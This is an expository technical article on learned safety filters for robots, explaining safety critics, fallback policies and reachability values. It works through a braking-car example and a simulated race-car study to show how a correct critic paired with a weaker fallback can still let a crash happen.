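# When a learned safety critic and its learned fallback policy disagree

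## Safety filters, safety critics and fallback policies

A safety filter is software between a robot's main controller and its motors. It checks whether the robot could still avoid an accident after each action the controller proposes, and substitutes a safer action if it could not. Many recent filters use two neural networks, a safety critic that estimates how safe a proposed action is and a fallback policy that controls the robot when that estimate is too low. The two can disagree, for example when the critic gives a good score to a situation from which only an excellent controller could recover, but the fallback policy is mediocre.

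*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), uses a robot vacuum cleaner as one of its examples. A vacuum cleaner on the landing above a staircase can illustrate the basic terms. Its state, $x$, is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion: position, heading and speed. The failure set contains every state the designer wants to rule out, here every state with a wheel over the top step. For the walking robots in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), the failure set consists of falls and collisions.

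The safety margin $g(x)$ is a number that is negative exactly when $x$ is a failure, and larger values mean safer states. For the vacuum cleaner, the obvious choice is the distance from the front wheel to the edge of the step. If there is also a vase on the landing, the designer takes the smaller of the distances to the step and the vase, so that $g$ covers both accidents. Some papers flip the sign of $g$, which only swaps every maximum and minimum below. A yes-or-no failure signal would also define the problem, but learning would be slow because the program would learn only from actual accidents, whereas a graded margin lets it learn from near misses too.

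The task policy is the controller that does the job, here the one that plans the cleaning route. It may propose unsafe actions, such as a fast sweep along the top step. The safety filter passes each action that is safe enough and replaces the rest. Designers like this division because the filter depends on the robot and its failure set, not the task, so one filter can serve many task policies, including ones still learning by trial and error.

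A state can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. The review's example is a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which is already unsafe even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The safe set contains only the states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever, so it is smaller than the set of states with $g(x) \ge 0$. A small set with this property is easy to find, since a robot that never moves avoids failure. Finding the largest one is difficult, but useful because a filter built on it interferes only when it has to.

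### The best achievable safety value

Write $f(x,u)$ for the state that follows when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$. The best achievable safety value $V^*(x)$ is the lowest safety margin on the trajectory from $x$ when every action is as good for safety as it can be. If $V^*(x)$ is zero or more, the state is in the safe set. If it is negative, no sequence of actions prevents failure. The value satisfies a recursion:

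$$V^*(x) = \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_u V^*(f(x,u)) \,\}$$

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin still to come, and the best future follows from the best next action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is 5 cm from the edge, braking leads to a state with value 2, and rolling on leads to a state with value −1. Then $V^*(x) = \min\{5, \max\{2, -1\}\} = 2$. If the vacuum cleaner takes the best actions, its closest distance to the edge will be 2 cm.

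Forces that real robots do not control, such as a gust of wind or a tug on the cable, also act on them, and their models are never exact. Engineers model these effects together as a bounded disturbance and add a minimum over it inside the maximum, so that $V^*$ becomes the margin the controller can hold against the worst disturbance within the bound. The formulas here omit the disturbance for readability. The study of such values is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

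With $V^*$ in hand, the filter rule is short. Let $u_{\text{task}}$ be the action that the task policy proposes:

$$\text{applied action} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V^*(f(x,u_{\text{task}})) \ge \varepsilon \\ \arg\max_u V^*(f(x,u)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line is the safest available action, the one with the highest value. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is zero in theory, but in practice designers set it slightly higher to allow for numerical errors and control delays. In the example, with $\varepsilon = 1$, rolling on has value −1, so the filter brakes. Some filters, such as the one in *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023), compare the threshold with the value of the current state instead of the value after the proposed action; the logic is the same. A filter with the true $V^*$ keeps a robot that starts in the safe set there permanently, because every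 safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, and the filter can always fall back on that action.

### Why exact computation stops at about six variables

The classical way to find $V^*$ is to lay a grid over the state space and store one number at each grid point. The program starts with $V = g$ everywhere and applies the recursion at every point until the numbers stop changing. The grid spacing introduces an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer, which is why *The Safety Filter* describes the computed value as correct "up to numerical error". *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) accounts for this error by computing two grid functions that provably enclose the true value from above and below.

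The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives the totals for 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than $10^8$, and six need more than $10^{12}$, at which size a single copy of the value function takes several terabytes. If a program finds the maximum over actions by trying every combination of action values at every point, its computation also grows exponentially with the number of action variables.

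Faster hardware shortens the computation, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe a solver for graphics processors that finishes a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds, on a grid with 31 points per variable. That is fast enough to recompute the value while the robot moves, whereas earlier practice was to compute it once, over minutes or hours, and look it up afterwards. A grid that coarse over 12 variables would have about $8 \times 10^{17}$ points, and at the same speed per point the computation would take more than 400 years, even if a machine had enough memory.

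The grid method can handle at most five or six variables. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an accurate model needs 12 variables for a flying drone and 30 to 50 for a walking robot. Designers can simplify the model until it fits, but the filter then protects only the motions the simplified model describes, such as those close to a steady walking gait.

### A critic in place of the grid

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually in simulation, can handle far larger problems. It replaces the table of values with a neural network and trains that network only on states that come up in the trials. The textbook method did not suit safety because it maximises a sum of rewards over time. Safety depends on a minimum over time, since one crash outweighs any number of comfortable moments.

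Replacing the sum with a minimum breaks the usual argument that learning converges, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain for a closely related problem in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. That argument needs the update to be a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two candidate value functions closer together by a fixed factor, so that repeated updates end at the same function wherever they begin. The update for $V^*$ is not a contraction, and its recursion does not even have a unique solution. Setting $V$ everywhere to any constant lower than every value of $g$ satisfies the recursion, but the resulting function is useless.

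Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)\, g(x) + \gamma \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_u V_\gamma(f(x,u)) \,\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If it ends, the score is the current margin; otherwise the old recursion applies. This version is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, which approaches $V^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked it against analytic and grid solutions on small problems and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

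A discount below 1 makes the value optimistic because it gives some weight to the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin from now on. The further away a crash is, the more of these favourable margins enter the average before it, so a state may receive a positive value even when a distant crash is unavoidable.

As a toy example, suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable crash, and −1 from then on. The true value is −1 throughout, but the discounted value $k$ steps before the crash is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. This is positive seven or more steps before the crash for $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 69 or more steps before it for $\gamma = 0.99$. At ten decisions per second, 69 steps is almost seven seconds, and few robots face an unavoidable crash that early. But if the margin at the crash is −0.1 instead of −1, the discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is already positive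 ten steps before the crash.

Practitioners therefore raise $\gamma$ during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 when they apply the discounted equation to a humanoid robot, and they note that the discount that makes training stable also makes the result inaccurate. The optimism is also specific to this equation. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues add a goal that the robot must reach, and their discounted value errs on the cautious side. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. This cannot change a margin's sign, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states stays where it was. However, a far-off failure gets a value only just below zero, and a small network error can make that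 value positive.

The safety critic $Q(x,u)$ is the network that learns from this equation. It takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate of the safety value of taking $u$ in $x$ and acting safely afterwards. With $x' = f(x,u)$ for the next state, its training target is

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\, g(x) + \gamma \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \,\}$$

The simulator supplies a large store of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and the margin. For each random batch, the training program computes the right-hand side with the current critic, or with a slowly updated copy that keeps the target steady, and adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the result. None of this requires the equations of motion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that compares the main methods, recommends reinforcement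 learning when the designer can run the system but has no formula for it. At run time the filter evaluates the network once per decision and passes the task action if $Q(x,u_{\text{task}}) \ge \varepsilon$. A safety filter of this kind is a critic filter.

### An actor in place of the maximum

The training target still contains a maximum over actions, and so does the second line of the filter rule. If the robot has five possible actions, the program evaluates the critic five times and takes the highest output. Most robots, however, have continuous actions. The four-legged robots in *Gameplay Filters* take 12 numbers per decision. Trying only 11 settings for each number would require about three trillion critic evaluations for every state in every training batch, and again at every time step on the real robot.

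Reinforcement learning deals with this through a second network, the actor $\mu$, which takes the state and outputs an action directly. Training computes which small change in the action would increase the critic's output, $Q(x,\mu(x))$, and adjusts the actor's weights to move its action that way. In soft actor–critic, the algorithm ISAACS builds on, the training objective also includes a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps the actor exploring and fades as training goes on. ISAACS adds a third network that plays the disturbance and learns to make the robot fail.

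The actor replaces an exact search for the best action in two places. During training, $Q(x',\mu(x'))$ replaces $\max_{u'} Q(x',u')$ in the critic's target. On the robot, the actor is the fallback policy, and the motors receive $\mu(x)$ when the filter rejects the task policy's proposed action. The procedure doesn't guarantee that $\mu(x)$ is the best action. Gradient ascent on the critic's output can end at a local maximum, and both networks are least reliable in states that training rarely visited. If training worked perfectly, the critic and actor would agree with each other and with $V^*$. The ISAACS paper calls a filter built directly on learned networks "only a best-effort safety filter", which cannot in general prevent violations.

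Safety on the robot therefore depends on the policy safety value $V^\mu(x)$ rather than on $V^*(x)$. $V^\mu(x)$ is the lowest safety margin on the trajectory from $x$ when the fallback policy $\mu$ is in control. It can equal $V^*(x)$ but never exceed it, and the difference $V^*(x) - V^\mu(x)$ is the fallback shortfall. The states with $V^\mu(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set of $\mu$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that this set lies inside the full safe set and is in general smaller. A vacuum cleaner that could stop 2 cm short of the stairs under perfect braking may go over the edge under the braking that its actor has learned. The filter can therefore pass an action because a way out exists, even when the fallback policy is not good enough to take it.

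## A braking car: how a correct critic and a weak fallback end in a crash

A car driving towards a wall is simple enough to work out by hand. Its state has two numbers, the distance to the wall $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. The safety margin is the distance itself, $g(x) = d$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres. Suppose the best possible braking is 5 m/s², so that the car can stop within $v^2/10$ metres. The lowest margin on that trajectory is the distance left over when the car has stopped:

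$$V^*(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The learned fallback policy brakes at only 4 m/s². It needs $v^2/8$ metres, so

$$V^\mu(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

A negative value is the distance by which the car would overshoot if the wall were only a line on the road.

In most states the two formulas agree on whether the car is safe. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) illustrates an unsafe state with a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a curb, and a safe one with a car a kilometre away. With the braking rates above, both formulas classify these examples the same way. At 80 km/h they disagree only when the car is between about 49 and 62 metres from the curb, where a crash is avoidable but the fallback policy doesn't avoid it.

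Suppose the car has a critic filter with a perfect critic and a threshold of zero, and ignore the short time between decisions. The task policy drives at a steady 10 m/s. At 15 metres from the wall $V^*$ is 5, and at 11 metres it is 1, so the filter lets the car continue. At 10 metres $V^*$ reaches zero and the fallback takes over. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. After 10 metres of braking, the square of the speed has fallen from 100 to $100 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 10 = 20$, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. The critic was correct that the car could still stop at 10 metres, but only with a controller that brakes harder than the fallback.

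### A constant threshold

The obvious repair is to raise the threshold $\varepsilon$, so that the fallback takes over sooner. The fallback shortfall is

$$V^*(x) - V^\mu(x) = \frac{v^2}{8} - \frac{v^2}{10} = \frac{v^2}{40},$$

which is 2.5 metres at 10 m/s. With $\varepsilon = 2.5$ the fallback takes over at 12.5 metres and the car stops just at the wall. But the shortfall grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s it is 10 metres. The same filter now hands over at 42.5 metres, the fallback needs 50, and the car hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s.

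| Speed (m/s) | Best stopping distance (m) | Fallback's stopping distance (m) | Shortfall (m) | Impact speed with ε = 0 (m/s) | Impact speed with ε = 2.5 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | no crash |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | no crash |
| 15 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

A threshold of 10 metres would prevent every crash at speeds up to 20 m/s. It would also keep the car from parking within 10 metres of the wall, even though the fallback can stop from 1 m/s in 13 centimetres. A single threshold has to be large enough for the worst state the car can reach, so it is larger than necessary in all the others.

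Real thresholds have the same problem, and designers usually have to find them by trial. Sue and colleagues derive a threshold of zero for an exact critic, but for a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, they chose 67.38 after a parameter sweep. Their critic adds up rewards, so the figure is not a distance. Raising the threshold made the car safer but lowered its task reward. They then built a filter to keep the bending angle of a soft silicone limb below 30°. They trained it in a simulator with a typical error of about 15°, and the real limb needed a threshold of 90. The limb stayed within its limits, but they describe the filter as very conservative. The threshold had to compensate for errors in both the simulator and the networks, and nobody could have known the right value beforehand. Hsu and colleagues also note in the ISAACS paper that a threshold on a learned critic needs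 manual tuning, which is difficult before the robot is in use.

### The step that fails

The guarantee of a safety filter is a proof by induction over time steps. Take $\varepsilon = 0$ and suppose the current state is in the safe set, so $V^*(x) \ge 0$. If the filter passes the task policy's action, the next state has a value of at least zero, because that was the condition for passing it. If the filter rejects the action, it applies the best action $u^*$ instead, and

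$$V^*(f(x,u^*)) = \max_u V^*(f(x,u)) \ \ge\ V^*(x) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The first inequality comes from the recursion for $V^*$, since a minimum is never larger than either of its terms. So in both cases the next state is in the safe set, and the same reasoning applies from there. No state in the safe set is a failure, because $V^*(x)$ never exceeds $g(x)$.

Now let the filter apply $\mu(x)$ in place of $u^*$. The equality on the left turns into

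$$V^*(f(x,\mu(x))) \ \le\ \max_u V^*(f(x,u)),$$

which is a ceiling, where the proof needs a floor. The next value may be negative.

Suppose the filter decides ten times per second and the car starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, where $V^* = 0$. After one step of the best braking, the car is 9.025 metres from the wall at 9.5 m/s, and $V^*$ is still zero. After one step of the fallback, it is 9.02 metres away at 9.6 m/s, and $V^*$ is −0.196. The car has then left the safe set, and no controller can bring it back. Each metre travelled under the fallback's gentler braking lowers $V^*$ by 20 centimetres, which adds up to the 2.5-metre shortfall over the 12.5 metres the fallback needs to stop.

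The proof works again if the filter uses $V^\mu$ throughout, passing the task policy's action only if $V^\mu(f(x,u_{\text{task}})) \ge 0$. The value of a fixed policy satisfies a recursion without a maximum:

$$V^\mu(x) = \min\{\, g(x),\ V^\mu(f(x,\mu(x))) \,\}$$

When the filter rejects an action, this gives $V^\mu(f(x,\mu(x))) \ge V^\mu(x) \ge 0$, which is the lower bound the proof needs. At 12.5 metres and 10 m/s, one step of the fallback takes the car to 11.52 metres and 9.6 m/s, where $V^\mu$ is still exactly zero. The argument does not require $\mu$ to be good. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact about fixed policies to construct barrier functions.

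The review by Hsu and colleagues contains a general theorem of this kind, which also covers disturbances. The review defines a safety monitor, the part of the filter that accepts or rejects actions, relative to a particular fallback policy. If the monitor's output is zero or more, that fallback must be able to keep the robot safe after the proposed action, whatever the disturbance. The review then derives the classical filter as a special case, with $V^*$ as the monitor and the optimal policy as the fallback. Pairing $V^*$ with a weaker $\mu$ doesn't meet the definition, because at 11 metres and 10 m/s the monitor's output is positive but the fallback crashes. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the theorem to AI systems that interact with people, points out that the fallback can be any policy as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will succeed.

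The theorem also requires the robot to start inside the invariant set that the fallback policy induces, as Wang and colleagues put it in their tutorial. For the car travelling at 10 m/s, this means starting at least 12.5 metres from the wall. If someone switches the filter on at 11 metres, it applies the fallback immediately, but the car still hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

With $V^\mu$, the fallback takes over earlier, by 2.5 metres (a quarter of a second) at 10 m/s and by 10 metres (half a second) at 20 m/s. The highest speed the filter allows at distance $d$ drops by about 11%, from $\sqrt{10d}$ to $\sqrt{8d}$. That seems a small restriction compared with a constant threshold, particularly as the car can still creep right up to the wall. A fallback that brakes at only 1 m/s² would be just as safe under this rule, but at 10 m/s it would have to take over 50 metres before the wall. The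 review by Hsu and colleagues makes the same point about filters in general, that a poor fallback has to step in often while a more effective one leaves the task policy more freedom.

By the same proof, a constant threshold $\varepsilon$ on $V^*$ makes the filter safe if $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the shortfall in every state the task policy can reach, because $V^* \ge \varepsilon$ then implies $V^\mu \ge 0$. For the car, this condition holds up to a speed of $\sqrt{40\,\varepsilon}$. But choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing how large the shortfall gets, which requires knowing $V^\mu$.

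### Critic error and fallback shortfall

A real critic is not perfect. Write $\hat V(x)$ for the value it estimates. The quantity that decides whether the filter is safe is how far this estimate exceeds what the fallback can deliver, and it splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(x) - V^\mu(x) \;=\; \underbrace{\hat V(x) - V^*(x)}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{V^*(x) - V^\mu(x)}_{\text{fallback shortfall}}$$

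The critic error can have either sign, and a perfect critic leaves the shortfall untouched.

Because the two parts add up, they can also cancel. Suppose a short training run produces a critic that underestimates $V^*$ by 3 metres everywhere. At 10 m/s the fallback then takes over at 13 metres and stops the car with half a metre to spare. A longer run removes the error, so the fallback takes over at 10 metres and the car crashes. The longer run has made the critic more accurate but the filter less safe. Someone who tests the critic only against the exact $V^*$ would see only an improvement, since the shortfall doesn't appear until the fallback drives.

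The fallback also depends on the critic, because the actor learns from how the critic's output changes with the action, and this change can be tiny. In the step worked out above, the best braking led to a value of 0 and the fallback's braking to −0.196. If the critic rates the harder braking 0.1 metres too low and the gentler braking 0.1 metres too high, it ranks them in the wrong order. An actor that follows this ranking at every step ends up with a shortfall of 2.5 metres, 25 times either error. At a hundred decisions per second, the difference between the two values shrinks to about 0.02 metres, so even smaller errors can reverse the ranking. A critic whose values look excellent on a plot may therefore still train a poor fallback.

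### What an actor–critic safety critic estimates

So far the critic has been trained to approximate $V^*$. A critic trained together with an actor usually approximates a different function, because its training target uses the actor's next action $\mu(x')$ instead of the maximum over actions. If the actor stops changing, the update is the discounted form of the recursion for $V^\mu$. Rao and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy this update is a contraction, so it has a single solution, which they call the safety value of that policy. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) proves the contraction both for a fixed policy and for the best policy. The two solutions are different functions. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the safety Bellman equation contains the best action and its solution gives the largest safe set, while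 the "self-consistency condition" holds for the value of any policy.

The car example shows how the critic moves from $V^*$ to $V^\mu$. The critic starts equal to $V^*$, the actor is frozen and brakes at 4 m/s², $\gamma = 1$, and each update applies to every state at once, again with ten time steps per second. At 10 metres and 10 m/s, the value starts at 0. One update lowers it to −0.196, the initial value one step ahead. After ten updates it is −1.6. The fallback needs 25 steps to stop, and after 25 updates the value reaches −2.5, which is exactly $V^\mu$. Each update passes information about the end of the trajectory back by one time step.

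If the actor is frozen and the critic is fully trained, the mismatch disappears. $Q(x,u)$ is then the value of taking the proposed action once and letting the actual fallback drive afterwards. The filter hands over at 12.5 metres, and the induction holds. The discount still makes the value optimistic, as described earlier, and if a trained adversary supplies the disturbance, a weak adversary adds more optimism. But a weak fallback no longer causes a crash by itself; it only makes the filter intervene earlier.

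### How the mismatch returns

Real training rarely ends with a frozen actor and a fully trained critic.

Some methods keep the maximum in the target, including Sue and colleagues' method and the one in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which learns $V^*$ from recorded driving data without constructing a policy. Such a critic learns that a car can brake at 5 m/s² if the data contain braking that hard, whatever the fallback does. This is harmless when the fallback can pick the best action, as with Sue and colleagues' soft limb, which had only four actions. Their safety theorem assumes an exact critic and an exact maximum, and they say that the guarantee is lost when training falls short of that. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which studies filters that work inside a learned simulator, defines the safety policy as the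 action with the highest value. With continuous actions, an actor is trained to find that action and may miss it.

Within one method, the critic's actual target can differ from the intended one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed *FAITH*, a method for humanoid robots, to approximate the optimal critic, but a "backup actor" supplies the next action in the target. The critic therefore learns the backup actor's value, which is optimal only if that actor is optimal. They describe the result as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, but the reasons they give are the discount and approximation error.

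Delay can also bring the error back, because the critic lags behind the actor while the actor keeps changing. In the car, a critic that had matched a hard-braking actor would still be 0.9 metres too optimistic ten updates after the actor had become gentler. If the actor has improved instead, the lag makes the critic too cautious. Small changes in the critic can also cause large changes in the policy. If swerving left has a value of 0.51 and swerving right 0.50, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse the choice, and the old values may be a poor guide to what follows. Rao and colleagues prove convergence for a method that learns safety and the task together, and they give this kind of jump as the reason the safety value must learn much faster than the function that determines the policy in their proof. ISAACS likewise updates its critic several times for every update of the controller.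 A simple precaution is to freeze the actor at the end and go on training the critic alone. The critic then needs data from the states the actor visits when it is in control, and Zhang and colleagues let their backup actor drive during part of the training for a similar reason.

Soft actor–critic trains a policy that draws its actions at random from a distribution, so the critic evaluates a noisy fallback. Designers often remove the noise for deployment by using the centre of the distribution. The noise-free fallback is probably better in most states, which would make the critic's estimates cautious, but this isn't guaranteed. Keeping the noise doesn't solve the problem, because the critic learns an average. If the noisy fallback stops a metre short of the wall half the time and half a metre too late otherwise, its average value is +0.25 even though it crashes in half of its attempts. Sue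 and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated car. Their filter prevented all violations for most of the task policies they tried, but with one of them the average safety rate was 98.8%, which they attribute to the randomness of the fallback's actions.

Finally, the fallback on the robot may not be the one that the critic evaluated. Even an identical network can behave differently on a different robot. An actor that brakes at 5 m/s² in simulation may brake at only 4 m/s² on a car with worn pads, but its critic still hands over control at 10 metres, which is correct for the simulator. In FAITH the difference is deliberate, because the backup actor is used only for training and the humanoid runs a separate filter network that corrects the task policy's actions.

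In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) had already asked which policy a safety critic should evaluate. Their critic estimates the probability of a future failure. If they had trained it on all their data, including the random behaviour from early in training, it would have given even cautious actions a high failure probability because reckless ones followed them. They therefore trained the critic on a policy that excludes every action whose failure probability, as estimated by the critic, exceeds a threshold. The policy then learned a harder task under the same constraint. They prove that every policy along the way keeps its failure probability below the threshold, assuming, among other things, that the critic's estimates are exact and that its training data cover every state and action the new task brings up. They make these assumptions for the analysis "but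 not in our experiments". In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as without the critic.

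## A simulated race car: the mismatch measured against the exact solution

For the braking car, $V^*$ and $V^\mu$ were one-line formulas. For a walking robot with 36 state variables, nobody knows either value, so when the robot falls, it is hard to tell whether the critic or the fallback caused it. Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS, their method for training a fallback policy together with an adversary, on a car with five state variables, which is close to the limit for a grid solution. They computed that solution and used it to score the critic and the fallback separately.

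### The car and its exact solution

The simulated car is 50 cm long and 20 cm wide, and it drives along a straight road 1.2 m wide, past five obstacles of its own size. Its state is its two position coordinates, forward speed, heading and steering angle. Ten times per second, the controller chooses an acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² in either direction and how fast the steering angle changes. The car fails if it touches an obstacle, leaves the road or turns more than 90° away from the direction of the road. The safety margin is the smallest of the distance to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the road edge and the angle left before the 90° limit, so it mixes metres and radians. A margin of 0.05 can mean 5 cm from an obstacle or 3° from pointing sideways.

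The disturbance alters the rate of change of each of the five state variables. In the filter tests its bound is 0.1, so it can, for example, push the car sideways at up to 10 cm per second or turn it at up to 0.1 radians per second.

The grid holds 91 million values, about 39 points per variable on average, and takes up 0.7 GB. The critic has 69,634 parameters, counting both copies that soft actor–critic trains, and takes up 284 KB. The grid solution also gives the best controller and an adversary that pushes the car as harmfully as possible when that controller is driving. Both are exact only up to the grid's error, so a few of the disagreements described below may come from that error.

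### Training the fallback against an adversary

A simpler way to prepare a controller for disturbances is to draw them at random during training, which roboticists call domain randomisation. But random pushes mostly cancel out. A constant sideways push of 0.1 m/s moves the car 10 cm in one second, whereas ten independent random pushes from the same range typically move it less than 2 cm. Hsu and colleagues compared the controllers from 400 random starting states. The controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones quickly became less safe as the pushes grew stronger. The ISAACS controller trained against the strongest adversary came close to the best controller.

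ISAACS first trains a controller without any disturbance, then trains a second network, the adversary, to make this fixed controller fail. The controller, the adversary and the critic then train together in simulated episodes of 20 seconds. The critic and the adversary update at every training step, but the controller updates only once every several steps, so the adversary can adapt to the current controller before it changes again. This matches the definition of $V^*$ with disturbances, in which the disturbance responds to the controller's choice. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the same reason for letting the disturbance learn faster, and adds that unequal learning rates help training converge locally under certain assumptions.

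Two networks that train against each other can also cycle through the same strategies. If the adversary pushes the car left, the controller learns to keep right. The adversary then learns to push right, and as the controller adapts, it loses its resistance to leftward pushes. ISAACS counters this with a leaderboard of past controllers and past adversaries. At intervals, the training program adds the current pair and simulates several episodes for every combination of controller and adversary. It ranks controllers by how often they survive and adversaries by how often they cause a failure, and drops the worst entry when a list exceeds its fixed size. Each new training episode draws its adversary from the leaderboard, favoring the more successful ones, so the controller keeps training against old attacks.

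The leaderboard makes cycling less likely but doesn't prove that training converges. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that naive adversarial training can oscillate severely and that most existing methods for training safety controllers this way have no convergence guarantee. Its algorithm provably converges, but only locally, to a pair of policies where neither side can do better by slightly changing its own weights. A much better controller may still exist further away, so such a proof does not rule out a fallback shortfall.

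The critic learns the value of the current controller against the current adversary, and the leaderboard affects only which transitions it learns from. The filter's formula uses the symbol for this controller network, which suggests that the deployed fallback is the policy the critic evaluated. But the leaderboard also stores earlier controllers, and Hsu and colleagues do not state whether they tested the last network or the one with the best record. If they tested an earlier one, the critic had last evaluated a different policy. They also do not state whether the deployed controller keeps the random noise used in training.

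### Four error rates

Hsu and colleagues evaluated the critic at each of the 91 million grid cells and simulated the controllers from each of them. They report four rates:

| Error | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's value is positive but the state is unsafe (false-safe) | 1.4% | not stated |
| The critic's value is negative but the state is safe (false-unsafe) | 20.4% | not stated |
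| The fallback fails against the exact adversary but the best controller survives | 10.4% | truly safe states |
| The fallback fails against the exact adversary but survives the learned one | 12% | all states from which the fallback fails against the exact adversary |

How often the critic is wrong when it calls a state safe depends on the missing denominators. Suppose that half of 1,000 states are truly safe. If both error rates are shares of all states, the critic calls 310 states safe, and 14 of those, or 4.5%, are unsafe. If the rate of unsafe states called safe is a share of the truly unsafe states, and the rate of safe states called unsafe is a share of the truly safe states, the critic calls 405 states safe, and 7 of those, or 1.7%, are unsafe. It is also unclear whether the rates cover the whole grid, because the paper gives them while describing plots of a single slice, with the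 car driving straight ahead at 1 m/s.

The 10.4% measures the fallback shortfall. Among states where an accident is avoidable, it is the share where the trained fallback does not avoid it. The true share could be higher, but not lower, because the exact adversary is optimal against the best controller and isn't designed to exploit weaknesses that only the fallback has. For example, if the fallback is slow to correct a drift to the left but the best controller is not, this adversary won't necessarily push left.

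Part of the critic's 20.4% false-unsafe rate may be correct for the filter's purpose. A critic that learned $V^\mu$ perfectly would give a negative value to every state from which the fallback fails, including some that are safe under $V^*$ and would therefore count as false-unsafe. If the 20.4% is a share of the truly safe states, up to about half of it could be an accurate assessment of a mediocre fallback. The rest would be real pessimism, which Hsu and colleagues do not explain. One possible cause is that soft actor–critic usually takes the lower of two critics' estimates, and another is the noise in the controller's actions during training.

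The safety of a critic filter depends on how often the critic approves a state from which the fallback fails. The paper does not give this number, and the four rates leave a wide range. Of 1,000 truly safe states, the fallback fails from 104 and the critic gives 204 a negative value, again assuming that the 20.4% is a share of the truly safe states. If all 104 are among the 204, the critic approves no safe state from which the fallback fails. If none are, it approves all 104, which is 13% of the 796 safe states it approves. Both kinds of error occur mainly near the boundary of the safe set, so the overlap is probably large, and the critic then rejects many of the safe states from which the fallback fails, as it did in the braking example.

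Simulating the fallback against the learned adversary to check whether a state is safe gives the wrong answer for 12% of the states from which the fallback fails. Those states include all the ones that no controller can save. For example, if 500 of 1,000 states are safe, the fallback fails from about 552 (the 500 unsafe states and 10.4% of the safe ones), and the simulation misjudges about 66 of them.

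### Every test started where the fallback could cope

The next test compared complete filters. The task policy was a planner with a penalty for approaching obstacles. Hsu and colleagues selected 395 starting states from which this planner alone violated a constraint but the trained fallback alone stayed safe against the exact adversary. They then ran the planner under each filter while the exact adversary pushed the car, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

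| Filter | Basis of the decision | Safe runs | Approximate crashes per 395 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, threshold 0 | sign of the critic's value | 94% | 24 |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | critic's value | 100% | 0 |
| Simulated match | one task action, then the fallback, against a single adversary | 99% | 4 |
| Robust rollout, 50 steps | one task action, then a fallback plan, against all disturbances within the bound | 100% | 0 |

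Every run starts in a state from which the fallback survives, so a filter that ignored the planner and always ran the fallback would have scored 100%. As long as the fallback drives without random noise against this adversary, the car can leave the states from which the fallback survives only on a step where the filter passes the planner's action. Each of the critic filter's crashes therefore includes at least one step on which the critic's value was high enough for the filter to pass the planner's action, and the car moved to a state that the fallback could not handle.

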